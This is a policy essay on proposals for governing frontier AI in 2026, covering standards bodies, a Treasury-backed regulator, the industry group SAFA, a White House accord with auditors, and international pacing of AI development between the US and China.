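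Gadinis concludes that AI needs an independent standards board instead of a regulator. His model is the reformed accounting board, whose members work full time, give up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control. Since 2009, a monitoring group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use the board's standards.

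This is a good way to protect the people who write the standards from both companies and politicians. But companies follow accounting standards when the law or a securities regulator requires it. An AI standards board could write an excellent rule on pausing and still need an agency to enforce it. Accounting boards have also never had to stop anyone within days.

Congress could reduce the delay by having the agency make most of its decision in advance. Suppose the agency approved a rule that any model able to break into a hardened network unaided must stay offline for 14 days. If a model failed the test, the SRO would send the result to the agency, which would have 48 hours to confirm the order keeping the model offline or publish its reasons for refusing. A government official would approve each order before it took effect, as both *Alpine* and the Fifth Circuit seem to require. The president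 could still tell the agency to refuse, but the agency would have to explain publicly why it was refusing despite the failed test.

### June and July 2026: export controls and the Treasury plan

In June the US government acted quickly without any such procedure. The Commerce Department's export controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the measures excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

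No private body could have done this. But Congress did not write export controls to judge whether a model is safe, and Anthropic had no published standard it could have met beforehand to avoid them. A developer that can't predict what will get its model banned has little reason to invest in passing the test and more reason to invest in lobbying.

Complaints about this improvised approach helped produce the next plan. By 20 July, less than six weeks after the order, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. According to the Claims Journal article, which Bloomberg's reporters wrote from anonymous sources, the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street, which feared AI-driven cyberattacks, and the AI companies, which wanted consistency. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen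 it.

The plan left open, among other things, who would pay for the body, what tests it would use, and what the SEC would do. The SEC's experience is with companies that sell securities to the public, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held. By September, Gadinis was saying that the body proposed by the Treasury would report to a Treasury official. If so, the plan had moved from an agency led by a commission to one run by a member of the president's cabinet.

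Politics first sped up the plan and then delayed it. Officials worked faster after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones and set off a fall in AI shares. David Sacks drew the opposite lesson from the model, blaming America for "tying itself in knots" with calls for government approval. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, apparently a version of the same plan. 李 reports that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, and Stan adds that it had too little support within the administration.

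Huang's opposition is unsurprising, because his company sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle. It also shows that a plan that depends on one president's approval can fail because two executives object. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

### SAFA: a body without a supervisor

The next day OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. That would be about six to eight months after Hassabis published his proposal, roughly as fast as the nuclear industry moved after Three Mile Island. Nearly everything known about the Standards Authority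 for Frontier AI (SAFA) comes from this report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan.

SAFA's main tasks would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn developers' earlier safety promises into specific standards, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). This could be valuable because developers have often promised to test for dangerous abilities without agreeing on what counts as a proper test.

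The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself, and some members doubted that CAISI, which tests frontier models for the government, had the resources to keep up. 李 reports that the group had not settled how membership would work either. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be in the first round, though SAFA might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

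Although the plan for SAFA leaves out the government, the candidates for its senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, and before that was a partner at a16z, the firm that urged antitrust agencies to stay suspicious of developers who share their plans. A chief executive with ties to the White House could help SAFA survive, but might find it hard to recommend a slowdown that the president had dismissed.

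The possible scientific advisers have ties of a different kind. Beth Barnes runs METR, which inspected Anthropic that autumn, and Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board while advising CAISI. They are among the people best qualified for the work, but an inspector who also advised a body funded by the company being inspected would need firm rules about conflicts of interest. The working group had not yet contacted everyone on the list, so the list shows whom the founders wanted more than who would join.

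SAFA's founders avoided both Congress and the White House, which left it with less authority. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have. Without a supervising agency, it would have no special protection from the antitrust suits that the companies already face. It also could not make Meta join. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new organisations, without solving the problem. By early December there was no public report that SAFA had launched.

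### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a new regulator, both signed.

They could do so at little cost. The accord asks each developer to build four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

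- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor to check them again
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the whole arrangement and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal requirement, though it says turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

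Unlike Google's proposed body, the accord covers training as well as release, so an auditor could in principle examine a model that a developer was using only internally. That is a real advance in a document that took weeks instead of years. But the accord sets no limit on the pace of development, and each company would hire its own auditor, as websites once paid TRUSTe. The published account also describes no way for one company to learn what another's auditor had found, so Worley's two companies would still be guessing about each other.

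The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on the first ones 65 days later, on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is due to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

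The wording is softer for the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

Although the scheme is voluntary, the government is closely involved in it. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and one of its vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had distrusted the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. His presence might reassure companies that they can discuss safety at these meetings, but it gives them no antitrust immunity. Officials who serve at the president's pleasure are also setting the timetable for what is supposed to be self-regulation.

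Companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards are due and possibly before SAFA exists to say who is qualified. Gadinis had already asked about California's licensed verifiers, "But what are they inspecting against?" The first auditors under the accord will probably have to audit each company against its own safety policy, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

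## What about developers and governments outside the body?

The White House accord covers six American companies and is only morally binding. It does not cover Moonshot, the Chinese company whose Kimi K3 model alarmed investors in July, or any army. Ordinary SROs can tolerate outsiders. When Laifen kept calling its hair dryers the fastest, other makers may have lost some sales, but they stayed in business.

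An outsider can do far more damage in a race. If Worley's game had a third company, C, that stayed out of a body A and B had joined, C could race while the two members held back. C would then take the whole $4 trillion market, and A and B would each lose the $1 trillion they spent. The better A and B kept their promise, the more easily C would win, and the public would still get a rushed AGI.

### How DNA makers screen their orders

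Gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, have already regulated themselves across borders to prevent a catastrophe. The danger is that a customer might order part of a deadly virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter got a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They included GENEART in Germany as well as American firms, and had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

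Members promised to check the complete DNA sequence of every order against a database of regulated pathogens that the consortium developed (Bionity). They also check who is ordering. The consortium updated these rules in 2017, and they now also cover how members handle data (SynBioBeta, 2018). By 2022 the consortium had 23 members.

Before joining the consortium, a company has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC notes that the consortium does not require another test. Companies outside the consortium can skip screening and save the expense. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says that members have most of the world's capacity but that screening is still voluntary, and argues for uniform standards. Even an 80% share is not very reassuring, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

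The consortium shows that competitors in several countries can adopt a common safety test without waiting for a treaty. But it has never had to ask its members to make less DNA. A company that stays outside may pick up the orders members refuse, but those orders won't help it overtake them. By contrast, an AI developer that stayed outside a pacing agreement could gain a decisive lead.

### American developers that stay out

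An AI body has few American companies to recruit, so each one that stays out leaves a serious gap. Thomas would start with developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, and only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has looked the most likely to refuse to join. In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown even without considering China, because "Elon Musk would never slow down" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Three months later, Musk publicly welcomed Amodei's plan for a slowdown, and SpaceX signed the White House accord. Neither step required much of him, but they suggest that a company may be more willing to join when all its rivals act at the same time.

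The body would also have to deal with companies that don't exist yet, because researchers can leave a member company and found a developer that has made no commitments to it. John Schulman, for example, helped found OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines.

A private body can invite outside companies to join and criticise those that refuse. If it also persuaded cloud providers to stop serving them, it would risk the kind of antitrust boycott case that the Fashion Originators' Guild lost. Congress could solve the problem more simply by making membership compulsory.

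### Chinese developers

Congress cannot make a developer in China slow down, and Chinese models are close behind American ones, although Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power. An analysis it cited put the total capacity of chips from Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, at about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

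Anthropic attributes Chinese developers' progress to smuggled chips, the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It says Chinese developers have used thousands of fake accounts to collect those answers. If Anthropic is right, the Huawei figures understate the computing power that Chinese developers can use. But Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. Good research in China may account for more of the progress than Anthropic suggests.

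Members of a private body could at least stop helping their Chinese rivals. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, said the company was the only frontier developer to refuse service to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in China. A body could require all its members to do the same and help them recognise fake accounts. But Chhabra also said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools mattered most, and governments set the export controls on those.

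Thomas thinks it would be unworkable for Chinese developers to join an American SRO. Some of the SRO's tests for hacking and biological risks would require security clearances, which foreign nationals can't get, and Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules. These are good reasons not to make Chinese developers full members of a supervised SRO, but a voluntary body could still include them in work that involved no secrets, such as reporting accidents.

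For closed models, Thomas would use the American market as leverage. The SRO would have to certify the American version of a foreign model before cloud hosts, resellers or other companies could offer it or products built on it. Foreign developers would have to meet the SRO's rules without voting on them, just as foreign companies follow American rules when they list shares in New York. Individuals could still get around the restriction, but Thomas points out that businesses account for most use. The rule would give a Chinese developer a reason to make its products safer, but would not affect how fast it trained models at home.

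### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are only some months behind the best closed models. With each new release, everyone further behind can start from a better model without paying to train it.

The companies that train these models are competitors in the race to build AGI, while the people who download them pose a different problem. Belfield argued in 2024 that frontier training would soon cost too much for any university, open-source group or start-up. If he is right, someone who modifies a downloaded model is unlikely to win the race, but might well use the model for a cyberattack.

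A private body could forbid its members to publish the weights of very capable models, but it could do nothing about models that non-members had published or what people do with those models on their own computers. Thomas's register of approved open-weight models would apply to companies that offer them to others. A model that failed the tests could be changed and tested again at the submitter's expense. But someone running a model privately would have no reason to consult the register.

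### Militaries

There is little public evidence of whether military AI is behind the leading companies, or by how much. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a frontier training run might need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. An army could hardly hide a data centre of that size, but it could hide what the chips inside were doing. An army could probably get a powerful model most quickly from a company.

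Members could refuse military work or agree on conditions for it, though an army might then turn to a company outside the body. Secrecy would be a problem even if the army chose a member. If OpenAI trained a classified model for the army, the body's inspectors would need clearance from that army's government. Without clearance, they could not tell whether OpenAI was within its limit.

### Treaties and mutual recognition

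Worley wanted an intergovernmental organisation to work alongside the SRO and deal with armies, but he did not explain how it would get states to comply.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests restricting access to chips. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international AI agency would check that each country was regulating them properly. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a register that gave each chip a unique identity, followed by random audits and eventually monitoring features in the chips.

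Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because many steps in making them each depend on one to three companies, while each item that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But he accepts that the case for his plan would be much weaker if better algorithms replaced computing power or developers could spread training across many sites. Algorithms have already improved enough for OpenAI to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Belfield also expects that building these institutions could take years or decades.

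Google and Thomas both favour reciprocity in the long run, with each country testing its own developers' models and accepting other countries' results. A model approved in Britain, for example, could then go on sale in America without a second set of tests. This would suit countries that trust each other, but a government might be lenient with its own leading company, so the others would need to inspect its testers. Reciprocity would apply to finished models, so using it for pacing would require each government to certify how fast its companies were improving the models they used internally. That is difficult to measure even with a company's cooperation.

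### The calls for an international slowdown

In June 2026, Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, described what a real slowdown would require. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause, and who would judge. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. One company could pause immediately, but that would mainly change which company was in front.

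Anthropic cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a class of missiles, as evidence that rivals can verify a deal. It admitted that such verification systems took decades to build and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

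The "Pacing the Frontier" petition followed in July. Its 1,224 original signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, which thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks helped to attract so many signatures. By one early count, the signatories included 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. Employees of Meta signed too, but SpaceX was "conspicuously missing". Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive told reporters the company had helped with the wording.

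Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some experts wanted a deal like those on nuclear weapons. Dean Ball, who designed the liability shield and now works at OpenAI, thought the United States and China were enough to begin with. Two governments could negotiate faster than the United Nations, but the Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks should help set the standards. It proposes working out verification through a process in the UN General Assembly.

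*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law required it. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei believed an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research.

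Microsoft's chief executive and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported the idea. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took it up at first, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the signatories asked every frontier developer to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because progress was likely to move faster than government.

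In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement among the leading companies could protect their positions, particularly if it restricted newcomers. That is a reason for someone other than those companies to set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary.

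*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, called for pacing to be on the agenda at the official talks with China due that month. IFP, another American think tank, recommended that the two governments use the talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. By the end of November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help contain an accident, but neither government can use it to check whether the other's developers have slowed down.

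### How far can the leaders slow down?

Many people object that if American developers slow down, China will take the lead. Amodei answers that a lead gives American developers room to be careful. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its models safe. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he wrote in his September essay that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

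If a follower doesn't slow down, the leading developers can delay the frontier by no more than the length of their lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and cut their speed by half, while a Chinese follower keeps going at full speed. The follower catches up after 12 months. By then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress, so they have delayed the frontier by six months. If they cut their speed by less, the follower would take longer to catch up, but the total delay would still be six months.

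The delay can be longer if the follower slows down too. Let *L* be the lead in months, *r* the leaders' speed as a fraction of normal, and *v* the follower's. If *v* is greater than *r*, the delay by the time the follower draws level is

*L* × (1 − *r*) / (*v* − *r*).

The table uses a lead of six months.

| Leaders' speed | Follower's speed | Follower draws level after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
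| Half | Full | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | Full | 24 months | 6 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | Three-quarters | Never | 3 months for every year |

Anthropic's complaint about distillation therefore weakens the objection about China. The more Chinese developers rely on copying American models rather than on their own research, the more they will slow down when there are fewer new models to copy.

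The length of the delay that safety requires also matters. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a very uncertain estimate that Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait before using new models in AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months. Even if America's lead were only a few months, it could probably be longer than that delay. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably require a deal with China.

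Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland's plan carries that risk, because America would use up its lead during the talks.

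Bauschard doubts that a single lead exists. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or drones, and a higher test score doesn't by itself win a war. He also cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A large lead could therefore give developers time but also make a conflict more likely.

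Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls. The controls help preserve the lead that would make a slowdown possible. But under Belfield's plan, chips are the reward for accepting inspections, and the United States can't offer them to China if it intends to withhold them whatever China does.
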